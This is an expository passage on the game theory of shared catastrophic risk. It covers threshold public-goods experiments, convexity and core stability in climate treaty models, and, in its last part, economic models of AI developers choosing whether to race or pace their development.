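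An equal share of the target is €20. If the other five pay theirs, a player who also pays keeps €20 for certain. A player who pays nothing keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. At the highest risk, paying is therefore in a player's own interest if the others pay too. But nobody can reach the target alone, so paying is pointless if the others do not.

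The others might also make up for someone who refuses. Five players could reach the target by paying €24 each, which would leave them with €16 instead of an expected €4. A player who was sure the others would do this could keep the full €40. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others that created such an imbalance. For three rounds, the software made three players pay the maximum and three pay nothing. Once the players could choose, those who had paid nothing still paid much less than the others. Groups did far better when players could announce what they intended to give, because the richer ones could promise to make up the difference and the poorer ones trusted them.

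Players in these games knew the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would succeed if players were only slightly unsure of the threshold and fail if their uncertainty exceeded a certain level. As Hurlstone and colleagues describe the experiment, each of the ten people in a group could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, everyone lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each version of the game.

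| Number of chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| 150 | 80% |
| Somewhere from 145 to 155 | 40% |
| Somewhere from 140 to 160 | 0% |
| Somewhere from 135 to 165 | 0% |
| Somewhere from 100 to 200 | 0% |

The payoffs determine where cooperation should break down. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of the loss by 1/w. An expensive chip is therefore worth 15/w + 0.05 to the player who buys it, which exceeds its price of €1 only if w is below about 16. The same chip is worth 150/w + 0.5 to the whole group, which is still €2 when w is 100. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore brings back the conflict between private and joint interest that a known threshold removes.

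Barrett and Dannenberg had found the same contrast in an experiment published in 2012. Taking the two experiments together, Hurlstone and colleagues put the probability of avoiding the loss at 85 percent when the threshold was known and about zero when its range was widest.

In later experiments with Milinski's ten-round game, uncertainty also did harm, but less. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Uncertainty generally reduced contributions, most of all when players did not know the odds. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that when the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from €0 to €240, the groups had about a 42 percent chance of avoiding the loss.

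Hurlstone and colleagues ran both versions again with 240 people in groups of six. Each person started with $40 and lost 90 percent of what they had left if their group missed the threshold. With a known threshold of $120, nine out of ten groups succeeded. With a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240, only three out of ten contributed at least $120. In two further versions, the players started with the same wide range but learned halfway through that it was narrower. Four out of ten groups reached $120 when the new range was $84 to $156, and seven out of ten did when it was $108 to $132.

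With so few groups, the improvement from three to seven could be due to chance, although the narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The researchers also recruited the known-threshold groups afterwards, instead of assigning people to them at random. Even after the narrow warning, only two groups gave the $132 ($22 per person) that would have made them safe.

These success rates with a known threshold are much higher than the half that Milinski and colleagues found at the 90 percent risk, although the expected loss is the same. Non-binding proposals and pledges may account for much of the difference, since Milinski's game did not include them. They were less useful when the threshold was uncertain, because players then pledged less than they had proposed and gave less than they had pledged. Even so, the groups facing the widest range gave about $101 on average,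 far more than the $11 or so predicted by a calculation based on pure self-interest. Contributions were still often too low to avoid the loss.

An agreement without enforcement can therefore hold when everybody knows the threshold for disaster and each member's contribution is needed to prevent it. A departure then causes the loss by itself, so the others do not have to carry out a threat that hurts them. In the running example, harm rises smoothly and each departure makes everyone only somewhat worse off, just as one chip matters little when the threshold is uncertain. The experiments do not settle whether treaty members would disband, because the players chose how much to give and could not leave the group. The groups were also small, and in the ten-round games everyone could see what the others had contributed.

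Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that countries should provide the enforcement themselves instead of relying on fear of crossing a threshold. Their model for this is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which threatened to restrict trade in the controlled substances with countries that did not join.

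## Checking the convexity assumptions

The existence theorems and the pricing rule rely on convexity. If it fails, the core may be empty, or the calculated price may lead the players to a bad outcome. Either can happen without the other, so each assumption needs checking against the result it supports.

| Assumption | What it supports | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each further unit of activity gains a player less than the one before | A price leads each player to one level of activity; step 2 of the balancing proof | A small change in a charge makes a player jump between very little activity and a great deal |
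| Each further unit of risk does at least as much harm as the one before | The shadow price identifies the best outcome; step 4 of the proof | The harm has a ceiling, so an extra unit matters less when the risk is already high |
| Activity is divisible | Permit markets clear; step 1 of the proof | Activity comes in large lumps, such as whole power stations |
| Harm has no thresholds | Marginal harm gives advance warning; each coalition has a single, definite worth | Harm jumps when the total passes some level |

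These assumptions are separate from the condition for a convex game.

### Gains that grow, and activity in lumps

Suppose a player's gain from x units of activity is x²/2, up to a maximum of 10 units, because its technology is profitable only on a large scale. If the charge is 4 per unit, the usual condition that marginal gain equals the charge gives x = 4. The player would then gain 8 and pay 16. It would do better to stop, and best to run at 10 units, where it gains 50 and pays 40. It chooses 10 units whenever the charge is below 5 and none whenever it is above 5, so no single price leads it to choose 6.

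Lumpy activity causes similar trouble even if every lump is equally valuable. Suppose three players each own a plant that either runs at 10 units, for a gain of 50, or stands idle. A contract fixes the total at 18 and gives each player six permits. If the price is above 5, no plant runs. If it is below 5, all three owners want to run their plants, which would take 30 permits. At exactly 5 the owners are indifferent, but the number of permits they use is a multiple of ten and can't equal 18, so no price clears the market.

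The core is empty too. Any two players can pool 12 permits, run one plant and gain 50. All three together have 18 permits, which is enough for only one plant. Each pair must receive at least 50, so the three players would need at least 75 in total, but they can gain only 50. The balancing proof fails at its first step because averaging the plans to run and to stand idle would require plants to run at half capacity, which they cannot do.

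### Starrett's argument

The second assumption, that harm rises ever faster, faces a more general objection. Kenneth Arrow had suggested that externalities arise because some markets are missing. If a factory had to pay each neighbour it affected for the right to make smoke, the price would make it take the damage into account. Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, argued that such markets cannot work, because a victim can always shut down.

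Suppose a laundry earns 100 when the air is clean and loses 10 for each unit of smoke. At 10 units it earns nothing and closes, so further smoke does it no more harm. It earns 100 with no smoke and 0 with 20 units, an average of 50. Convexity would require it to earn at least 50 at the halfway point of 10 units, but it earns 0 there.

Murty (2006), in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities*, explains why this leaves no price that balances supply and demand for rights to make smoke. If the price of a right is positive, the laundry does best to close and sell an unlimited number of rights. If the price is zero or negative, the factory wants more rights than anyone will supply.

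Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, accept that these markets fail but blame the design of Arrow's markets rather than externalities themselves. As Murty describes their reply, air, land and water can absorb only so much waste. If people own shares of that limited capacity and trade them, nobody can offer an infinite number of rights, and the market can reach an efficient outcome. *Externality, Convexity and Institutions* goes further and argues that harmful externalities have no special connection with non-convexity.

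Murty thinks both sides are partly right. A lake's capacity to absorb waste is a fixed natural resource, and trading it causes no special difficulty. But firms produce the pollution itself, and people may suffer from it directly. Where they do, Murty finds that Starrett's non-convexity remains.

### Baumol and Bradford's version

A tax on smoke does not require the laundry to sell anything, so it can avoid Starrett's objection. According to Murty, a suitable tax can support any efficient outcome, provided that the victims' own choices are convex for a given level of smoke. But an outcome that such a tax supports need not be efficient, as William Baumol and David Bradford showed in 1972. They studied the set of all outputs the economy can produce, rather than a single victim, and found that this set can be non-convex if the harm is strong enough. A tax equal to marginal damage may then lead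 to an outcome that is worse than another one close to it.

Suppose an economy divides one unit of labour between electricity and laundry. A fraction e of the labour makes e units of electricity. The rest washes 1 − e units of laundry, but smoke spoils a fraction e of it, leaving (1 − e)² clean. If a unit of either product is worth 1, the economy can produce 1 by making only electricity or only laundry. If it splits its labour equally, it produces 0.5 of electricity and 0.25 of clean laundry, worth 0.75 in total. The marginal condition for an optimum holds at this equal split, where total output is worth the least.

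Even weak harm causes some non-convexity. If smoke spoils only a tenth as much washing, an equal split gives 0.475 units of clean laundry instead of the 0.5 that convexity would require. *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set* (1988) makes the same point about economies with constant returns, where any harmful externality, however minor, can produce a non-convexity. Stronger harm may leave society with many separate local optima. Prices and taxes can move the economy between them but cannot change which combinations are possible, and they may lead it away from the best optimum.

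### A loss that can happen only once

A single catastrophe breaks the second assumption in a particularly simple way. Suppose every small unit of activity carries the same chance of causing the catastrophe, if it has not already happened. The chance of surviving two batches of activity is then the product of the chances of surviving each, which gives a survival probability of e^(−R), where R is the shared risk. If the catastrophe would cost V, the expected loss is

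V(1 − e^(−R)).

One unit of R gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, two units give 86 percent, and four give 98 percent. Marginal harm is V × e^(−R), which is highest when R is zero and falls towards zero as R grows, because an extra unit of risk does less harm when catastrophe is already likely.

How much this matters depends on how large R can get. If R never exceeds 0.1, marginal harm stays within 10 percent of its initial value, and it is reasonable to treat harm as proportional to risk. A flattening loss also causes no problem if the players' marginal gains fall fast enough. Suppose the four players in the running example, who each gain 10x − x²/2, face a total loss of 160(1 − e^(−R/40)). Marginal harm starts at 4 and falls slowly, while their marginal gain falls from 10 to zero as R rises to 40. The two are equal only when R is about 33 and the price is about 1.75, and this is the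 true joint optimum.

One can check the convexity assumptions in practice by plotting the marginal gain and the total marginal harm against R. The pricing rule is safe if the marginal gain starts higher and the curves cross once. If they cross several times, there are several candidate values of R to compare. If the marginal harm starts higher and then falls below the marginal gain, the outcome at that crossing is worse than at nearby values of R.

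### Four players and a bounded loss

The following example has a crossing of that last kind. Four players each choose an activity between 0 and 1 and gain 2 per unit. A catastrophe would cost 10 in total, shared equally, so each player's payoff is

2x − 2.5(1 − e^(−R)).

A player acting alone always chooses full activity, because it gains 2 while its own expected loss rises by at most 1.58. The total risk R is then 4, each player gets −0.45, and the joint payoff is −1.82. If nobody does anything, R is 0 and so is every payoff. Every level of R in between is also worse than doing nothing, and the joint payoff is lowest, at −4.78, when R = 1.61. Marginal harm and marginal gain both equal 2 at that point, so the condition that defined the shadow price holds at the worst choice the players could make.

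Starting from full activity, partial restraint is also useless.

| Players who stop | Gain given up | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.82 |

The loss avoided is greater than the gain given up only if all four players stop. Suppose a regulator sees all four at full activity and sets a charge equal to the current marginal harm. The charge is only 0.18 per unit, so everyone pays it and carries on, and the regulator measures the same marginal harm again and keeps the charge. If nobody had been active at the start, the marginal harm would have been 10, a charge at that level would have kept everyone at zero, and the regulator would again have had no reason to change it. Both outcomes are stable under this rule, and the rule doesn't show the regulator which is better.

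It would not help to charge each player for all the harm its activity adds, rather than a marginal figure times its activity. When the other three are fully active, a fourth player adds only 0.31 to the total loss, so it would still rather run and gain 2.

A cap of zero and a fixed charge above 2 both work because neither weakens as the risk rises. The players can also find a suitable price in a market if the number of rights is limited. Suppose anyone who is active must pay 2.2 per unit, split equally among the four players, so that each receives 0.55 for every unit of total risk it accepts. If the total can be at most 4, each player would receive 2.2 for accepting all of it but suffer 2.45 in harm, so all refuse. Any price between 2 and 2.45 has this effect. The upper limit is the average harm per unit of going to 4, far below the marginal harm of 10 at the optimum.

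If players could sell rights without limit, each would accept 100 units for a payment of 55, since a player can lose at most 2.5. This is the failure Starrett identified, and the sales limit of 4 prevents it in the way Boyd and Conley proposed.

### Why the agreement can still be stable

Under the gamma convention, the worths of coalitions in this example are as follows.

| Players in the coalition | Worth | Worth per member |
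|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −0.91 | −0.45 |
| 3 | −1.36 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

A pair that left would face two outsiders at full activity. It would lose 4.32 by holding back and only 0.91 by joining in, so it joins in, and a trio does the same. No coalition can do better than the full agreement, which gives each player 0, so the core is non-empty. Yet step 4 of the balancing proof fails badly. If the risk is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, the average total loss is 4.91, but a constant risk of 2 gives a total loss of 8.65. The proof's condition is sufficient, and this game is balanced without meeting it.

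The agreement also passes the test for free riding. A player that leaves runs at full activity whatever the others do. The other three would together lose 4.74 if they continued to hold back and 1.36 if they resumed, so they resume, and the leaver gets −0.45 instead of 0. Unlike in the running example, disbanding is in the remaining members' own interest. The leaver would gain only if the others continued to hold back, which would give it 0.42.

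This second result depends on how dangerous one player is by itself. Suppose the survival probability is e^(−R/4) and the total loss is 24. A single active player then creates a 22 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 63 percent. If one player leaves, the other three lose 3.98 by continuing to hold back and 5.38 by resuming, so they hold back. The leaver gets 0.67, up from 0 inside the agreement. The full agreement is still in the gamma-core, but it no longer passes the free-rider test.

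For identical players with constant or diminishing gains, the gamma-core remains nonempty even without convex harm. The averaging argument behind Stamatopoulos's condition still works because members of a departing coalition are never more active than outsiders, and so get no more than the average player. But it assumes that the players reach an equilibrium, which convexity would help to guarantee.

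Price support and core stability can therefore each fail while the other holds. With the bounded loss, the usual pricing rule fails but the agreement is stable. In the running example, where gains and harms are convex, a price of 4 works, but the core is empty if outsiders stay together.

### Thresholds

A threshold is a level of risk at which harm suddenly jumps. Below it, an extra unit of risk does no more harm than usual, so a charge based on current marginal harm does not account for the jump.

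A threshold can also leave a coalition's worth undefined. Suppose three players each choose an activity between 0 and 1 and gain 1 per unit, but each loses 5 if the total exceeds 1. Any division of the one safe unit is an equilibrium, because nobody wants to go over the limit. A pair that leaves might therefore get anything from nothing to the whole unit. If every pair expects the whole unit, satisfying them all takes a total of 1.5, but only 1 is available, so the core is empty. If every pair expects nothing, an equal split satisfies them all. The players need a rule for who may use the safe amount before they can test the core.

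The same jump can help an agreement. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) models countries that cut emissions and face a catastrophe if their total cuts are too small. Its main example has 20 countries. Each unit cut by any country slows gradual climate change, which benefits every country by 1, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. If total cuts are less than 600, each country also loses X.

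If the countries just meet the threshold, each cuts 30 units and gets 600 − 450 = 150. If they ignored the catastrophe, they would do best to cut 20 each, for a payoff of 200 − X. Meeting the threshold is therefore worthwhile if X is at least 50. If one country quits while the others still cut 30 each, it would cut only 1 unit and get 570.5 − X, so it prefers to stay only if X is at least 420.5.

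Above 420.5, the countries face a coordination problem. Each is willing to do its part if the others do theirs, so a treaty only has to assure each that the others will. Between 50 and 420.5, avoiding the catastrophe is best for everyone together, but each country would rather leave it to the others. Barrett finds that no treaty can avoid the catastrophe anywhere in this middle range. If the threshold is 4,000 instead of 600, the middle range runs from 16,200 to 19,800.5, and a treaty succeeds only between about 16,361.5 and 16,371.5.

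The middle range exists because cuts also slow gradual climate change. This benefit makes meeting the threshold worthwhile for the group even when X is small. But nearly all of the benefit from one country's cuts goes to other countries, so it gives each country little reason to stay in the agreement. If cuts only prevented the catastrophe, the group and the individual country would both want to meet the threshold whenever X was at least 450.

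Barrett also shows how a treaty could remove the temptation to leave in the laboratory game in which six players had €40 each and needed €120 in the common fund. Under the treaty, each member pays €20. If one leaves, the other five agree to put in €84 between them, which leaves the fund €36 short. The leaver's best option is then to pay the €36 itself and keep €4, compared with €20 inside the treaty. The remaining members punish the leaver by contributing less, and they gain from it, since they keep €23.20 each. This works only if they can commit before the leaver decides what to pay, and if everyone knows exactly where the threshold is.

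Suppose the countries know only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range. One more unit then reduces the chance of catastrophe only a little, as in the experiment with chips. The next table uses Barrett's payoffs and gives the smallest loss per country at which removing the risk completely makes sense.

| Threshold | Smallest X for the countries acting jointly | Smallest X for each country, if the others do their part |
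|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 421 |
| Between 590 and 610 | 55 | 590 |
| Between 550 and 650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| Between 500 and 700 | 150 | 6,800 |
| Between 450 and 750 | 263 | 10,950 |

Some of these figures differ from Barrett's. He puts the individual requirement for the narrowest range at 8,703, but his formula for a country's best reply gives 590. His figure suggests that even slight uncertainty ruins coordination, while 590 suggests that countries can tolerate a little uncertainty but not much. That is closer to the dividing line that Barrett and Dannenberg predicted and then found in the laboratory.

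Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not cause this problem in the model. If countries care only about averages, they replace X with its expected value. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports experimental results consistent with this. Fear of crossing a known threshold made collective action almost certain, even when players did not know how large the loss would be.

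Barrett assumes that losses are limited. Weitzman had argued that if the worst outcomes are bad enough and not too unlikely, the expected benefit of cutting emissions is infinite. Barrett points out that each country would then want to cut emissions as much as it could on its own, leaving nothing to negotiate. But the expected benefit can be infinite only if the possible loss of welfare is unlimited. Barrett finds that when losses are limited, a somewhat higher chance of extreme thresholds makes little difference.

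### Caps and charges that do not follow current harm

If marginal harm gives the wrong signal, the members can choose the total first and use a price only to reach it. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, proposed starting with a standard, but their reason was that nobody could measure marginal damage well enough to set the ideal tax. They admitted that such standards would be somewhat arbitrary. With a bounded loss or a threshold, a standard also has the advantage of staying the same when current marginal harm is misleadingly low. To choose it, the members must compare whole outcomes, such as R = 0 and R = 4, because they cannot tell from marginal figures which of two separate optima is better.

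A fixed charge fails more easily than a cap because it has to exceed the gain of every player that should stop. Suppose one of the four players in the bounded-loss example gains 3 per unit instead of 2, and treats a charge of 2.5 as the full cost of its activity. That player would continue, and would cause an expected loss of 6.3 on its own. A cap of zero would stop it without anyone having to know its gain.

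A charge that varies with a player's own activity can work where a single price cannot. The player who gains x²/2 chooses either 0 or 10 at any constant price. If its first six units are free and each further unit costs 10, it chooses 6, because no unit is worth more than 10 to it. This charge acts as a cap with a penalty for exceeding it. *Core Equivalences for Equilibria Supported by Non-linear Prices* is part of a wider literature that uses such prices to support core outcomes.

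Murty's remedy also combines prices with quantities. It draws on Duncan Foley's work on public goods, in which people decide unanimously, at current market prices, how much of a shared good to have and how to pay for it, while firms choose what to supply. Murty adapts this approach to externalities and shows that equilibrium and efficiency then coincide again, even without convexity. Some addition to prices seems necessary, since Leonid Hurwicz proved that no decentralized procedure using a finite list of signals can guarantee efficiency in every economy with externalities. But unanimity is a demanding requirement, and players who misstate their harm could exploit it.

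### Approximate stability in large groups

Lumpy activity matters less when there are many players, because at most eight permits go unused however many owners there are. With eight plant owners instead of three, there are 48 permits, enough to run four plants, and an equal split gives each owner 25. Five of them could leave with 30 permits, run three plants and get 30 each, so a cost of 5 per member would deter them. With 98 owners, an equal split gives each about 29.59. No group can get more than 30 per member, so a cost of 0.41 per member would keep everyone in.

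Shubik and Wooders prove a general result of this kind for games with a few types of player and ever more players of each type. They assume that two separate groups can do at least as well together as apart and that the payoff per player is bounded, but they do not require gains or choices to be convex. In a large enough game, there is a division that no group can improve on by more than a small amount per member, though the payoffs of a small fraction of the players may need to be adjusted.

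Shubik and Wooders's theorem does not cover the original game with a shared risk, because it requires that a coalition's worth not fall as the number of players grows. In the running example, a player acting alone is worth 13.5 among four players and −22.5 among eight, since more outsiders add more risk. Shubik and Wooders mention that economies with a pure public good fail the same requirement. The game meets the requirement once a contract has fixed the total, because a group's gains from using its own permits do not depend on how many outsiders there are. Flåm similarly remarks that convexity matters less for shadow prices under a fixed total if the members are many and small. Having many players can therefore help to carry out a cap once it is agreed, but does not help the players reach that agreement.

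### Recent results without convexity

Two recent papers seek exact results instead of approximate ones. *Decentralization in Non-Convex Economies with Externalities* (Graziano, Pesce and Platino, 2023, revised March 2026) studies people who exchange goods, care about what others consume, and may have non-convex preferences. To recover the link between the core and prices, it lets a person join several coalitions at once and commit a different share of resources to each. This creates many more possible objections, so fewer allocations survive. The paper proves that the surviving allocations are exactly those that some set of prices supports. If preferences are convex, the extra coalitions make no difference.

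The theorem describes what a price-supported allocation must withstand, but it does not guarantee that one exists. In the paper's first model, people take the consumption of those outside their own reference group as given, so its equilibria need not be efficient. A second model adds markets with personal prices for the externalities. It builds on earlier work by Valery Vasil'ev, who assumed that nobody is worse off when others consume more. A shared risk violates this assumption. Neither model includes production. The approach may eventually help with shared risks, but it does not yet provide a price for the four players with a bounded loss.

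Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games*, study games in which each coalition's worth comes from an optimization problem that may involve indivisible choices and nonlinear payoffs. Their test replaces this problem with a simpler one, in which each activity has the value it would have by itself and can run at any fractional level. The core is non-empty exactly when both problems give the grand coalition the same total. The dual of the simpler problem, a linear programme that prices each player's participation, then gives every division in the core.

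Their smallest example has two players, each controlling one activity. An activity is worth 1 if it takes place alone, but both are worth nothing if both take place. The simpler problem ignores this conflict and gives a total of 2. The players can get only 1 between them, and each would demand the 1 it could get alone, so the core is empty. As in this example, a coalition's worth in their model depends only on its own members' resources, so outsiders cannot reduce it.

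The test also requires that activities be worth no more together than the sum of their separate values. When the loss is bounded, they are worth more together. In the four-player example, one unit of activity lowers the joint payoff by 4.32, but two units lower it by only 4.65, rather than twice as much (8.64). Du and colleagues list games with this property as an open question.

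## Whether competing AI developers fit the model

Companies that compete to build advanced AI resemble polluting countries in that each company keeps the profit from its own progress, while a serious accident with a powerful system could harm everyone. The two cases differ in other ways that affect both the core and the price of risk.

| Part of the game | Countries that pollute | Companies that build AI |
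|---|---|---|
| Activity | Emissions | Speed of development, or the capability reached |
| Private gain | Output from burning fuel | Revenue, and perhaps a decisive lead |
| Effect of rivals' activity on that gain | None | Loss of customers, or of the whole prize |
| Shared risk | The sum of all emissions | A chance of catastrophe, which may depend mainly on the most advanced system |
| Who bears the harm | The players | Mostly people who are not players |

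### Harm to people outside the agreement

In the running example, the four players bear all the harm, so a price of 4 accounts for all of it. Suppose instead that the players are AI developers and that each unit of risk also causes the public a harm of 4. The best level of activity for the developers and the public together satisfies 10 − x = 8, so each developer would choose 2. The developers, counting only the harm to themselves, would still agree on 6. Under the gamma convention, no group of them would gain by leaving that agreement, but the agreement would create 24 units of risk instead of 8.

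A government could join the game as a fifth player on the public's behalf. Under Chander and Tulkens's payment scheme, the public would pay the developers to cut back. Going from 9 units to 2 costs each developer 31.5, or 126 for all four. The public suffers half of the harm, so it would pay half of this cost, 63. It would avoid 112 in harm, for a net gain of 49. This division is in the gamma-core, but a government that can legislate does not need to accept it.

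Rivalry has the opposite effect on the developers' price. Leave the public out again, and suppose each unit of a developer's activity takes 1 from the profits of each of its three rivals. Acting jointly, the developers would count this loss as well as the risk. They would set 10 − x = 7 and choose 3 units each, although the risk to themselves justifies only a cut to 6. The extra restraint protects their profits. If those profits would otherwise have gone to customers as lower prices or better products, the agreement is partly a cartel.

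### Risk that depends on the leader

If the danger comes from the most capable system, the shared risk depends on the highest activity level instead of the sum. Suppose each of the four players in the running example suffers 4 times the highest activity level. When all four choose the same level, the harm is the same as before, and the joint optimum is still 6 units each, with a payoff of 18.

This time no player has a reason to depart from the optimum. Each unit above 6 gains a player less than 4 and adds 4 to the harm it suffers. Going below 6 gives up gains without reducing harm, because the other three players keep the maximum at 6. No player can get more than 18 under any arrangement, since its own activity sets a minimum on the harm it suffers. The equal split is therefore in the core whatever outsiders do, even if they stay together after a departure, the assumption that left the core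 empty in the original example.

However, every common level from 6 to 10 is also a Nash equilibrium. If all four players are at 9, they get 13.5 each, and a player that slows down alone only loses profit. The players may need an agreement to slow down together, though they do not need one to stop free riding.

The price of risk is harder to define in this case. At the optimum, one more unit from any one player adds 16 to the total harm, but one unit less from that player doesn't reduce it. A player that is behind also adds no harm until it catches up. A cap on the highest level avoids both difficulties.

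### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) combine rivalry with a risk that depends on the leading firm. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention, as several heads of AI companies had recently said they wanted to do.

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster may occur at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate of disaster, depends on how far the leader is above the threshold. It may jump at the threshold, and above that it either rises at a decreasing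 rate or stays constant.

If A₁ and A₂ are the capabilities, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress makes its profit grow at rate α, and its rival's progress shrinks that profit at rate β. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If both pace, advancing at speed g and staying at the threshold, each gets 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its initial rate of profit. If both race at full speed and the hazard above the threshold is a constant h, each gets 1/(r − (α − β) + h) times that rate. For hazards that vary, Fudenberg and Koh define an effective hazard, the constant h that would make racing worth the same amount. They then find three cases for equilibria in which the firms respond only to the current capabilities and threshold.

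| Effective hazard | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

The two cutoffs differ because of rivalry. A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. It recovers (1 − g)β if its rival slows too, but nothing if it slows alone. Slowing together is therefore worthwhile at a lower hazard than slowing alone.

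For example, let α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and r = 2, with a constant hazard of 0.9. The hazard lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both patterns are equilibria. Each firm gets 0.667 if both pace and 0.526 if both race. Both firms prefer that both pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too.

Where a firm starts also matters. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to wait. A leader already far above the threshold races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much danger.

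Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety research helps mainly by reducing what a firm gives up when it paces. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close the speed of safety research comes to the firms' top speed.

### What the two firms would agree on

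With two players, a division is in the core if it is efficient and gives each player at least what it would get alone. Fudenberg and Koh do not compute a core, but one of their results matches the second condition. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, threatening to race forever after any breach sustains permanent pacing exactly when each firm does at least as well under pacing as under mutual racing. This threat is more credible than a threat to disband a climate treaty, because a firm whose rival is racing does best to race too.

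In the middle case, the gamma convention does not give a firm a single worth, because a firm on its own can expect 0.526 if the two race and 0.667 if they pace.

Pacing meets the second requirement but may fail the first. In this model each advance multiplies a firm's profit, so each adds more than the last, whereas gains are usually assumed to be concave. If the firms can make side payments, they may therefore do better by concentrating development in one of them. The totals in the example are as follows:

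| Plan | Total for both firms |
|---|---|
| Both race | 1.05 |
| Both pace | 1.33 |
| One stops, and the other paces | 1.40 |
| One stops, and the other paces for 0.8 units of time, then races | 1.43 |

Any division in the core must share out at least 1.43, so joint pacing is not in the core. Two firms that could pay each other freely would rather close one development programme and let the other eventually go past the safety threshold. They would accept the danger because a disaster costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also took losses to society into account. They also find cases in which, even without side payments, both firms do better by taking turns to develop than by pacing.

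The model does not satisfy most of the assumptions behind the existence theorems. Risk is not the sum of the firms' activities, gains are not concave, and harm is not convex, since the hazard levels off and the loss can happen only once. The gamma-core with two players is still nonempty, because two firms acting together can always copy what they would do separately. The model therefore cannot show whether three or more developers could reach a stable agreement.

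### Hidden progress

Developers often have internal systems more advanced than the ones they have released. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's progress becomes visible, and begins to produce profit and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race for a while before its rival notices, and it keeps the lead it has built even if the rival races in response.

In the numerical example, a firm that cheats gets 0.62 if discovery takes half a unit of time and 0.70 if it takes two units. Pacing is worth 0.667, so it holds only if discovery takes no longer than about 0.98 units. In that time, a racing firm's own progress would multiply its profit about sevenfold. Pacing can't be sustained if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, however quick the discovery, but it can be sustained with any delay if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff.

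The core assumes that members keep their agreement, so it does not capture this problem. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal progress could shorten the lag, and that companies could benefit from committing to such disclosure.

### A loss that everyone shares

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) examines a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of intellectual work at or beyond human level. It argues that the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both players gives neither a reason to hold back from moving first.

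Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss to each player if it is not, I the cost of deploying it, and S the follower's share of the prize. The payoffs are:

- to the leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- to the follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following. A player prefers to lead when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). Suppose the follower gets nothing, the system is safe with a probability of 80 percent, deployment costs 8, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. Each player then prefers to lead once V exceeds 10, and this threshold stays the same if the loss is 200.

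But the loss does not cancel out when a player compares deployment with a world where nobody deploys. Deployment gives the leader a positive payoff only if V exceeds 35, and it raises the two players' combined payoff only if V exceeds 60, because both bear the loss.

| Value of AGI | Incentives |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | Neither player wants to deploy first |
| 10 to 35 | A player deploys first only if it expects the other to deploy otherwise |
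| 35 to 60 | A player gains by deploying first even if the other never would, but the two together lose |
| Above 60 | The two together gain from deployment |

Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region". It widens as the possible loss grows, because only its upper limit rises. If each player would lose 200 in a catastrophe, the range is from 10 to 60.

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. But the payoffs in this range favour a pause more than Tan's conclusion implies. When V is 20, the leader gets −12 and the follower gets −20, whereas both would get 0 if neither deployed. Neither gains by breaking an agreement to wait if it trusts the other to keep it. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly find, in a model where the players choose before the race begins, that restraint can be stable if the loss from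 a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that once a race is under way, each player assumes its rival will go ahead. The dispute is therefore about what the players expect of each other, as it was with the treaty members who might disband. When V is between 35 and 60, the problem is harder because a player would be tempted to deploy even if it fully trusted its rival.

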